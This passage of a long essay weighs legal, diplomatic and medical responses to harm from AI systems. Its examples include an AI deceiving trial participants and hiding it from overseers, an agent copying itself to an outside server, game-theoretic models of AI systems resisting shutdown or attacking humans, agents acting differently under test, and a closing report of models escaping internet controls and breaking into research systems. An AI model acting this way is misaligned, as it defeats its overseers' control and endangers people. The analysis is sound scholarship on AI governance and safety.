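A penalty of just over 300 would be enough to deter this vendor, because its average payment would then exceed the 30 it saves. But courts seldom know how much a company saved. A penalty of 1,000 should deter any company that weighs the odds and stands to gain less than the harm it causes.

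In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) describes the "multiplier principle", which sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of punishment. In his example, a violation with a 25% chance of punishment would need a penalty of four times the harm. He argues that this formula is often wrong, and that the best penalty can be lower or higher depending on how the law sets penalties.

American courts can order a defendant to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies this only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) agrees that the chance of escaping liability should decide the matter, and sees no good reason to require that the defendant acted wickedly or on purpose.

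Whether this is fair depends on who caused the undetected harms. If one vendor skipped ten tests and caused ten harms of 100 each, it owes 1,000 in total, and the large penalty only makes it pay what it already owes. That is close to the restitution proposal, although the money should ideally go to all ten groups of victims. If ten vendors each skipped one test, the one that gets caught also pays for the harms the other nine caused. Retributive justice forbids punishing a vendor for what others did, even if the punishment is an effective deterrent.

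Multiplying damages also makes mistakes worse, since a court that blames the wrong vendor would take 1,000 from it instead of 100. The threat of paying 1,000 might lead vendors to destroy records. If that cut the chance of detection to one in twenty, the average payment would drop to 50.

Detecting more harm is therefore better than relying on huge penalties. If vendors had to keep records that let people trace half of all harms, a penalty of 200 would have the same average effect as 1,000 did before. The law could also charge only 100 to a vendor that reported the harm itself. In the UnitedHealth case, if the allegation about appeals is true and only patients who appeal get paid, the multiplier would have to be more than 100. Automatically reviewing refusals would be more sensible.

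### Strict liability and near misses

Victims may go uncompensated even when everyone knows which developer caused the harm, because an AI catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers will give this risk too little weight unless courts can make them pay for it earlier, after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

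He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer harm worth $100,000, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

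Weil would therefore let each participant collect another $20 million in punitive damages.

Under the multiplier, $2 billion makes the developer bear the full risk only if an accident like this was certain to happen and come to light. If only one in ten such systems would have had an accident that exposed its faults, the developer would pay $200 million on average, and the court would have to award $20 billion to bring that average up to $2 billion. Few companies could pay that much, so the problem Weil set out to solve could return.

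Weil acknowledges that such risks are hard to estimate, but replies that regulators have to estimate them too, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. He also concedes that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to set them at many times the compensation. In his example, they would have to be 200 times the compensation.

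A retributivist could accept heavy punishment for a developer that knowingly took such a gamble, especially if she thinks people deserve punishment for the risks they take as well as the harm they cause. But Weil would allow these payments even when the developer was not at fault. Calling them "punitive" would condemn a company that may have done nothing wrong. They make more sense as a charge for creating danger, and the law could describe them that way.

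Weil favors strict liability for ordinary compensation, so that victims need not prove carelessness. He argues that this is easier for courts, which would not have to decide how much care is reasonable in a new technical field. It would also give developers a reason to look for better safety methods, while a negligence rule only requires them to follow established ones. A careful vendor would sometimes have to pay for an accident that nobody could have foreseen. This seems fair as long as the payment is treated as a cost of doing business, because otherwise the patients would bear the loss, and they were no more at fault than the vendor.

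Politicians and campaigners disagree about how far to extend liability for harm caused by AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that in September 2025 US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would let people bring product liability claims under federal law against AI developers and those who deploy their systems. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

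An Illinois bill would instead protect developers of frontier models from some lawsuits over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Developers would be protected if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This limit on liability resembles the retributive idea that people should answer only for culpable wrongs. Applied to compensation, though, it could leave the victims of a careless but not reckless developer to pay for their own injuries.

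Liability also depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe. Weil accepts that it works badly if such accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent large ones. He would require developers to buy insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that an insurer would examine each system before its release.

Ramakrishnan (2026) thinks that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects "perverse", partly because society relies on the developers themselves to discover and understand the risks. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating those risks properly before harm occurs. This is the stronger position for catastrophes, which no payment could repair and which might leave no survivors to compensate. If an AI system deletes one hospital's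 records, good documentation and a reliable duty to pay could be most of what is needed.

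## How would a diplomatic response work between humans and powerful AI systems?

People could respond to a powerful AI system much as a country responds to another country that has wronged it. They would state the complaint, ask for an explanation, apply limited and reversible pressure, and lift it once the system complies. This makes sense only if the system has goals of its own and can understand an offer. Each side must also have something the other wants, which may no longer be true if AI systems become far more powerful than people.

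### How states respond without a common judge

Often no court can impose a settlement on two states, so an injured state may have to press its own claim. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafted the articles on state responsibility, warns that countermeasures can be abused, especially because some states are much stronger than others. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002) commends the articles to governments but does not make them a treaty.

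An injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate before it takes countermeasures. It must keep them proportionate and end them once the other side complies, which includes repairing the damage. The articles also set some narrower rules:

- If its rights are in urgent danger, the injured state can act before giving notice.
- It may only withhold something it owes the other state, such as landing rights under a treaty. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the safety of diplomats.
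- As far as possible, it must choose a measure that it can reverse.
- It must suspend the measure if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

A response need not take the same form as the wrong it answers. In the 1970s, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal found this proportionate. The International Law Commission points out that if states could respond only in kind, the worst offenders would benefit, because a decent state would be unwilling to do the same.

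Irreversible measures are harder to justify. When Hungary abandoned a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, and the International Court of Justice later held that the diversion was disproportionate. The International Law Commission adds that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not the purpose of countermeasures. A wrongdoing state may owe an apology, but the apology must not take a form that humiliates it.

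The rules also cover mistakes. A state that takes countermeasures over a wrong that never happened may itself have broken the law. Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule gives a state that believes it was wronged a reason to investigate first, although a powerful state may ignore it if no court can hear the case.

### Defensive acts that look hostile

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. If a country buys missiles because it fears an invasion, its neighbor can't be sure that they are only for defence and may buy missiles too. The first country then takes the neighbor's missiles as proof that it was right to worry, even though neither wanted a war.

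Jervis thought the security dilemma was most dangerous when attacking was easier than defending and when preparations for the two looked the same. A state that can defend itself easily can wait to see what its neighbor does. If it can buy something useful only for defense, such as fortifications, it can protect itself without alarming anyone.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis added psychological causes. Leaders tend to see the other side's behavior as more planned and coordinated than it is. They know they mean no harm and assume the other side knows it too, so they mistake its fear for aggression. But he did not think every conflict was a misunderstanding. A concession that might calm a frightened rival could encourage an aggressive one, so a diplomat has to work out which kind she is facing.

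On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Some of the crew reported that it was descending toward them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. Navy investigators suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

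The crew had some reason to be afraid, because an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before. They also sent several radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots may not have realized the warnings were for them. Iran's government called the attack deliberate.

President Ronald Reagan expressed regret but defended the ship's action, and the United States made no formal apology. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

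The settlement came nearly eight years after the attack, but it shows that enemies can agree on compensation without agreeing on who was at fault. Its drawback is that the families never received an admission of fault. The case also shows the value of records that neither side's fear can distort, since the ship's computers correctly recorded the climb that some of the crew got wrong.

### Answering an AI system in the same way

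Suppose a much more capable successor to the hospital's agent manages the records of a whole hospital network. The staff discover that it has copied its own files to an outside server. This looks like an attempt to escape, but the agent may only have been making a backup before scheduled maintenance, as it does with other important files. If the staff cut off all its access, an agent with goals of its own may conclude that they are about to delete it.

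A response modeled on the law of countermeasures would begin with the complaint. The staff would tell the agent what they had found, order it to stop copying itself, and ask why it had made the copies. They would check its answer against the activity logs. In the meantime, they would suspend its access to outside servers, a restriction they could easily reverse. They would keep a channel open for its replies and lift the restriction once they had accounted for every copy.

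The order of these steps may need to change. A state can often wait weeks for a reply, but a program can copy itself again in seconds, and warning a hostile system would give it time to prepare. It would therefore be sensible for the staff to cut off outside access before asking questions. They should still avoid deleting the agent if a milder measure will contain it, because deletion might destroy evidence and they could be wrong about what it was doing.

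The comparison with international law is also imperfect because the hospital has no treaty with its agent. Restricting the agent is closer to retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as withdrawing voluntary aid. The agent could not take the hospital to court for breaking these rules, so the hospital would follow them because they are prudent.

### Why the two sides might fail to agree

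War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a way to divide those things that both would prefer to fighting. This idea is known as the bargaining model of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies it to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that war between these systems and humanity is a significant risk even if both sides act rationally.

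Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20% of everything they are fighting over. Each side can then expect this share from war:

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

If a war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over and leave each expecting 40%, any deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than fighting. They can bargain over how to divide the 20% that the war would have destroyed.

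The deal becomes impossible if both sides are too optimistic. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division can give both sides 56%. With these losses from war, agreement fails once each side puts its own chances above 62.5%.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. No one has fought such a war before, and people can't infer an AI system's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Humans and AI systems may analyze the same evidence differently, and humans may be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI as obedient. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when neither side knows the other's real strength.

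Even if both sides agreed on the odds, a shift in power could prevent a deal. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, because AI systems are improving quickly. The winner of a war this year keeps what is left for both years. Humans can expect this much from fighting now:

0.9 × 0.8 × 2 years = 1.44

If humans keep the peace, the most they could get this year is everything, which is worth 1. Next year the AI system could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it would leave them at most 0.28. Their total would be at most 1.28, less than the 1.44 they could expect from attacking now. The AI system would promise them more next year to avoid being attacked now, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

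Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent a shift in the balance of power. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous because they leave less time to negotiate, and AI capabilities sometimes jump as developers train larger models. Some bargains would also shift the balance of power. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch would immediately become weaker, so it might refuse one even if that was what people wanted most.

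The two sides might also fail to limit a war once it had started. Goldstein uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If one side fights a limited war and the other fights a total war, the first gets nothing and the second gets 0.3. Fighting a limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

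The economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides in a war between people can often find an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These focal points work better when each side has the same kind of thing to lose. An army may spare enemy cities partly to protect its own, for example, but AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and their data centers might be inside human cities. This asymmetry could also make tit-for-tat difficult, because one side may be unable to respond with anything comparable.

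Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and helping humans and AI systems trade. These seem sensible because they could reduce the danger without requiring trust. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. That might limit a war, but it would also give the AI systems a protected place to organize and build weapons, so it could cause the power shift he warns about.

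### Why both sides might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law could make peace more attractive. They consider AI systems that are partly misaligned, moderately powerful and able to plan strategically. Such a system might resist being shut down, but it would run a real risk of losing a war with humans.

At present, the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would support the company. The system, in turn, can't pursue its goals if its owner deletes it, so it has a reason to disable anyone who might do so. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the system as a human "attack". These are their illustrative payoffs:

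| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers have the advantage, citing Jervis, and that the winner takes everything the war has not destroyed. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

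Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because it already expects humans to delete it if they can and so has nothing more to lose. A threat works only if the system believes it will be better off complying. This is a problem for retaliation as well as for criminal law, and it is why humans may have to make an offer before they make a threat.

A right not to be shut down seems to be such an offer. Suppose humans could still make the system work for them but faced a legal penalty for deleting it. Salib and Goldstein model the result like this:

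| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

When humans exploit the system, it now does better by obeying than by attacking. Humans also do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. The result is peaceful but strange, because humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the system. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

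The peace is also fragile. In the first table, humans who attack a peaceful system get 5,000. The right gives x of this to the system, which must receive more than 1,000 to prefer obeying. Humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it:

x > 1,000 and 5,000 − x > 3,000

Any x between 1,000 and 2,000 works. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, x would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999, so no x would work. Because every gain for the system is a loss for humans, the system also has reason to doubt that humans will respect its right for long.

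The argument is only that a right to protection for AI systems is, by itself, an unreliable way to prevent a war. These results do not settle whether people owe AI systems that protection for moral reasons.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. Corporations already have these rights. For example, the hospital network's agent might agree to rebuild an old records system in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep the computing time, and the right to sue if someone destroyed what it had earned.

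A contract that simply banned war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. Courts could enforce small contracts, though. If a hospital refused to hand over computing time it had promised, a court could order it to pay, and both sides would still be there to make another deal.

Without a contract, a buyer who receives goods and refuses to pay gets 5 points in Salib and Goldstein's example, compared with 3 for an honest trade. If a court can make him pay what he owes plus some legal costs, cheating brings him only 2. Each honest trade gives both sides 3 points, and they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking:

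| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. How much trust they need depends on how much trade is worth. Let V be each side's long-run gain from trading, and q the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice if:

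qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

If V is 6,000, each side must think the other is more than 50% likely to keep the peace. If V is 10,000, about 17% is enough. If V is 5,001, each side must be almost certain, so trade that is barely more profitable than war would do little to prevent war.

Salib and Goldstein also assume that trade can go on for a very long time. They leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is too optimistic, because if each trade has a chance s of being the last, the expected gain is 3/s, which exceeds 5,000 only if s is below 0.06%. The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentage doesn't matter, but if the relationship is likely to end soon, adding more possible trades won't make the expected gain large enough.

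The model also gives a player who attacks after many trades a total payoff of only 5,000, as though it lost all its earlier earnings. A real AI system might keep those earnings and use them to attack. Peace would then last only if the system found future trade more attractive than war at every stage, not just at the beginning.

Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. All of this evidence is about people, who have similar needs and can't copy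 themselves, so it may not apply to AI systems.

Contracts could also make punishment useful again. An AI system with property has something to lose, so a court could fine it for fraud or ban it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties for seizing power on how much the violation helped the system become uncontrollable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. These penalties may be proportionate to preventing a disaster, but they could far exceed what the system deserved for the harm it had done.

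### Would an AI system keep its promises?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should not make deals with a young AI system that could become a superintelligence. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine people offering to let such a system grow in return for a share of the universe's resources. People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this comes from emotions that evolved in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly. An AI system might learn to keep promises when doing so was useful without acquiring such emotions.

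Once the system had become superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. The page compares this to the treaties that European colonists made with Native Americans and broke when the tribes could no longer resist. Even a sincere promise might not help, because the later system could regard it much as an adult regards a promise made at age four.

According to the page, an AI system might be able to bind itself, but humans could not tell whether it had. A used-car buyer faces a similar problem. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. She should buy the car only if it is more than 80% likely to work. If she can't tell good cars from bad ones, dishonest sellers will bring her bad ones, and her distrust will then hurt honest sellers too.

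Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot that inspects another program and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code is written in different languages. Humans can't yet inspect an AI system well enough to do the same, so the method might let two superintelligences trust each other while leaving people out.

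Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids part of this objection because it doesn't rely on honor. Each contract is small, courts can enforce it, and a system that cheats loses future business. Salib and Goldstein also agree that trade would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity at almost no risk to itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals. The two pairs disagree about how long AI systems will be dangerous but still dependent on people.

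### Would the stronger side still need to bargain?

Salib and Goldstein think this period could last a long time, because people may have something to sell even if AI systems are better at everything. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system whose computing time was extremely valuable might likewise pay people to maintain its machines.

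This works only if people don't use up whatever the system needs most. A system short of computer chips could trade them food or electricity. If it were short of electricity, though, it might prefer to let them "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. The theory of comparative advantage, on which Alice's example relies, shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the stronger side would gain more from trade than from taking everything.

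Humans could try to ensure that AI systems would still lose a lot in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch, which might deter AI systems even if it were unreliable, or a device that would wreck advanced chip production after an AI takeover. The device is risky for the reason Jervis gave, since an AI system might see it as preparation for an attack even if people built it purely for protection. If it went off after a false alarm, as the Vincennes's missiles did, nobody could quickly undo the damage.

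Humans are currently the stronger side, so they may see no need to bargain. An AI company that shuts down a dangerous system gets most of the benefit, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. That is a good reason not to leave diplomacy entirely to the company.

### Could rights make the danger worse?

An AI system that can own property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system might trade peacefully until it could easily win a war. But they argue that rights would make little difference to very weak systems, which humans could still control, or to overwhelmingly strong ones. For systems in between, they expect war by default, so rights would at worst delay it.

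That reply depends heavily on the first table. If humans could control such systems by other means, or not build them, then peace would be possible without giving AI systems rights, and giving them wealth could make people less safe. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that banning the creation of dangerous AI systems until researchers can make them safe might be wise, if it were feasible.

People might also lose power without any war. If AI systems earned more than people year after year and bought land, companies and newspapers, humans could end up with little control over their future even if every sale were voluntary. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or to unlimited copying. These limits would be essential, but harder to enforce as the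 systems grew richer.

Salib and Goldstein favor granting the rights early, when doing so would require a sacrifice and so show that humans wanted peace. Some fear that the rights would be hard to withdraw, but Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite against AI systems after a serious attack. However, an AI system has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily take away. The law would need to state clearly which acts would end an AI system's rights, so that a system that followed the rules could expect to keep what it had earned.

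### Is there anyone to negotiate with yet?

Salib and Goldstein don't regard today's systems as strategic rivals, because humans can still switch them off. Their example is GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Even a more capable system could be a party to a deal only if it had fairly stable goals, remembered what it agreed to, and could control what it does later.

Many AI agents don't clearly meet these conditions. An agreement with one copy of an agent may have no effect on how other copies behave, or on how the same copy behaves after the vendor retrains it. For now, the hospital would usually do better to negotiate with the vendor, which can sign a contract, pay compensation and change the software.

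AI companies have nevertheless begun to make promises about their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run them) for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. It made these commitments partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

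In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic also promises to explain its reasoning to Claude, to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and to give it more autonomy as trust grows. No model can enforce these promises, and most are so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the company had broken them. The promise to keep the models' weights is more definite. It makes retiring a model reversible at little expense to the company, and outsiders could in principle check whether the weights still exist.

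## How would a medical response work, and what limits it?

A medical response to harm from an AI system would contain the danger, find its cause, correct the fault and test the correction. It has two main weaknesses. Containment and correction can go on for as long as someone thinks the system is dangerous, and a company that investigates itself may overlook its own recklessness.

### Quarantine without blame

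A health authority may isolate someone with a dangerous infection even if he caught it through no fault of his own. The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks a state may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason, and Gregg Caruso has developed this idea into a broader theory of criminal justice. Caruso, in *Retributivism, Free Will, and the Public Health-Quarantine Model*, gives the argument in four steps:

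1. Criminals do not deserve to suffer for what they did, because nobody has the kind of free will this would require.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible for having caught them.
3. It is still sometimes right to quarantine carriers, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, it can be right to detain a dangerous criminal even though he does not deserve to suffer.

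Most of the controversy is about the first step. Caruso argues that luck shapes people's genes, upbringing and character, and that their efforts to change themselves depend on the same luck. For readers who still believe in free will, he adds that punishment does such serious harm that anyone who wants to inflict it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that people can deserve it. He thinks nobody has managed this in more than two thousand years of debate. A retributivist could answer that such a demanding standard might rule out detention too, because philosophers also disagree about when we may harm someone who endangers us through no fault of his own.

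Because Caruso bases detention on self-defense, he allows only the least restrictive measure that keeps others safe. Some minor offenders might need only monitoring. The state should try to rehabilitate the people it detains, as doctors try to cure people in quarantine. Even if someone must be detained permanently, the state must not make his life worse than safety requires. Caruso would focus mostly on prevention, since a country needs quarantine only when it has failed to stop an outbreak. For crime, this means dealing with causes such as poverty, abuse and addiction.

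The quarantine model also protects innocent people better than deterrence does. In *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, Caruso repeats Pereboom's objection that deterrence could justify framing an innocent person after a series of unsolved crimes. Quarantine could not justify this, because that person is no danger to anyone. For the same reason, it gives the hospital no grounds for warning its staff by ruining the employee who wrote the ambiguous instruction.

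The argument is easier to accept for today's AI systems than for people. These systems probably can't deserve punishment anyway, so a hospital can restrict a dangerous AI agent without taking a position on free will.

### Objections to the analogy

Critics point out that a health authority can quarantine people who have not yet infected anyone, and that by the same reasoning a state could detain people who have committed no crime. Defenders of the medical model reply that predictions of violence are too unreliable to justify such detention. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous people and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous people and 99 harmless ones, so if the state detained everyone flagged, about 92% of them would be harmless.

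This reply depends on the test being poor. Many people would still object to locking up someone who had done nothing wrong, however accurate the test, and retributive justice can explain their objection more easily than the quarantine model can. The problem is much less serious for software, because if a test wrongly flagged 99 harmless agents, nobody would go to prison and their vendors would only have to pay for further checks.

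Saul Smilansky raised a different objection in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011). If nobody deserves hardship, he argues, the state must compensate the people it detains by making their confinement as pleasant as possible. He calls this "funishment" and thinks it would be extremely expensive and deter almost no one. One could reply that a state owes people in quarantine decent conditions but not luxurious ones.

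Deterrence is still a problem when the medical model is applied to AI. Moving an agent to a secure server gives its vendor little reason, beyond lost sales, to be more careful next time. Other measures, such as fines or liability, would have to deter the vendor.

### Learning from mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the flight for its approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

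The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The regulator normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

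A similar system for AI could have helped the hospital. If the agent had nearly deleted live records elsewhere a month earlier, a confidential report could have warned every hospital that used it.

Investigators in medicine and aviation often use root-cause analysis, in which they ask why something went wrong, then why that cause existed, and so on until they reach something they can change. Peerally and colleagues (2017), in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, argue that the name wrongly suggests a single cause. They also criticize hospitals for settling on weak remedies, such as reminding staff to take care.

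People who report mistakes need to know when they could still face discipline. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), the safety engineer David Marx distinguishes honest errors from risky habits and recklessness. Applied to the deleted records, his distinctions look like this:

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An employee writes "clear old files" without noticing that it is ambiguous | Console her and make the system harder to misuse |
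| Risky habit | Engineers skip the deletion test when a release is late, because nothing has gone wrong before | Coach them and remove the pressure to skip it |
| Recklessness | A manager who has read reports of lost patient records orders the release without the test | Discipline him |

In a just culture, a slip that harms 400 patients gets the same response as one that harms nobody, whereas like-for-like retaliation would treat the two very differently. But the last row requires a judgment about culpability, so a just culture includes an element of retributive justice and is not purely medical.

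The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether other people with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If most of the vendor's engineers would have skipped the test, disciplining one of them would leave the cause in place. In a company where everyone is reckless, this comparison can excuse a reckless engineer, so it should include engineers from outside the company.

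### Michigan's experience with admitting errors

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation without waiting for them to sue. It investigated each case first. If the care had been unreasonable, it apologized and made an offer. If it thought the care had been appropriate, it explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court.

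Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied the results using records from 1995 to 2007:

| | Before the program | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
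| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by about 36%, lawsuits by about 65%, and average monthly liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, by about 59%. These figures are strong evidence against the fear that admitting errors must greatly increase lawsuits.

The Michigan results are weaker evidence that the program caused the improvement. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without persuading an outside insurer. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals used comparison hospitals and found improvements in some measures at some hospitals, but no general fall as large as Michigan's.

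Lower costs may also mean that some patients accepted less than a court would have awarded, so a fair program should encourage patients to get independent legal advice before they sign anything.

An AI vendor would find it harder to copy Michigan's approach, because the health system there had the records, employed the people who made the mistakes and controlled the money. After the deletion, the hospital knows which patients missed care and the vendor knows why the agent did it, but each has a reason to wait for the other to admit fault first. Before the agent starts work, they could agree on who will investigate, who will tell the patients and how they will divide the payments.

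### Treating the agent that deleted the records

The hospital would first stop the agent from deleting anything, but let it continue harmless work such as sending reminders. The vendor would warn every other hospital using the same version, because each copy could make the same mistake.

Next, staff would save the agent's activity logs, the exact instruction it received, its settings and a copy of the version that made the mistake. They would have to do this before the vendor installed an update, which might destroy the evidence needed to find out whether the update was the right repair.

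Finding the cause is in one respect easier than in surgery, because nobody can make a surgeon relive the same morning under different conditions. The vendor can give copies of the agent the same task with invented records and change one thing at a time. The results might look like this:

| Conditions | Runs out of 100 in which the agent deleted appointments |
|---|---|
| The original instruction and permissions | 40 |
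| A clearer instruction | 2 |
| The original instruction, with an employee confirming each deletion | 3 |
| Both changes | 0 |

With these invented numbers, either change prevents most of the losses, so the employee's wording wasn't the only cause. Requiring confirmation would probably be the better correction, since it doesn't depend on thousands of hospital employees always choosing their words carefully. Making both changes would be better still. The vendor would also have to find out why its staff skipped the test that could have revealed the problem.

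The corrected agent then needs much more testing than 100 runs. Suppose it still deletes appointments once in every 1,000 tasks. The chance that it passes 100 tests in a row is:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The vendor would therefore miss the fault nine times out of ten, and a hospital that gave the agent 100 such tasks a day would lose records about every ten days. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the vendor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Even that number is enough only if the tests resemble real work and the agent doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

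The hospital should inform the patients without waiting for any of this. A patient who has missed a cancer scan needs a new appointment today, whether or not anyone has found the cause. The hospital can tell her what it knows, admit what it doesn't know and contact her again when the investigation ends.

### How OpenAI dealt with its agents in 2026

Investigations in 2026 included most of these steps, but often late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal tests of their hacking ability, the company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

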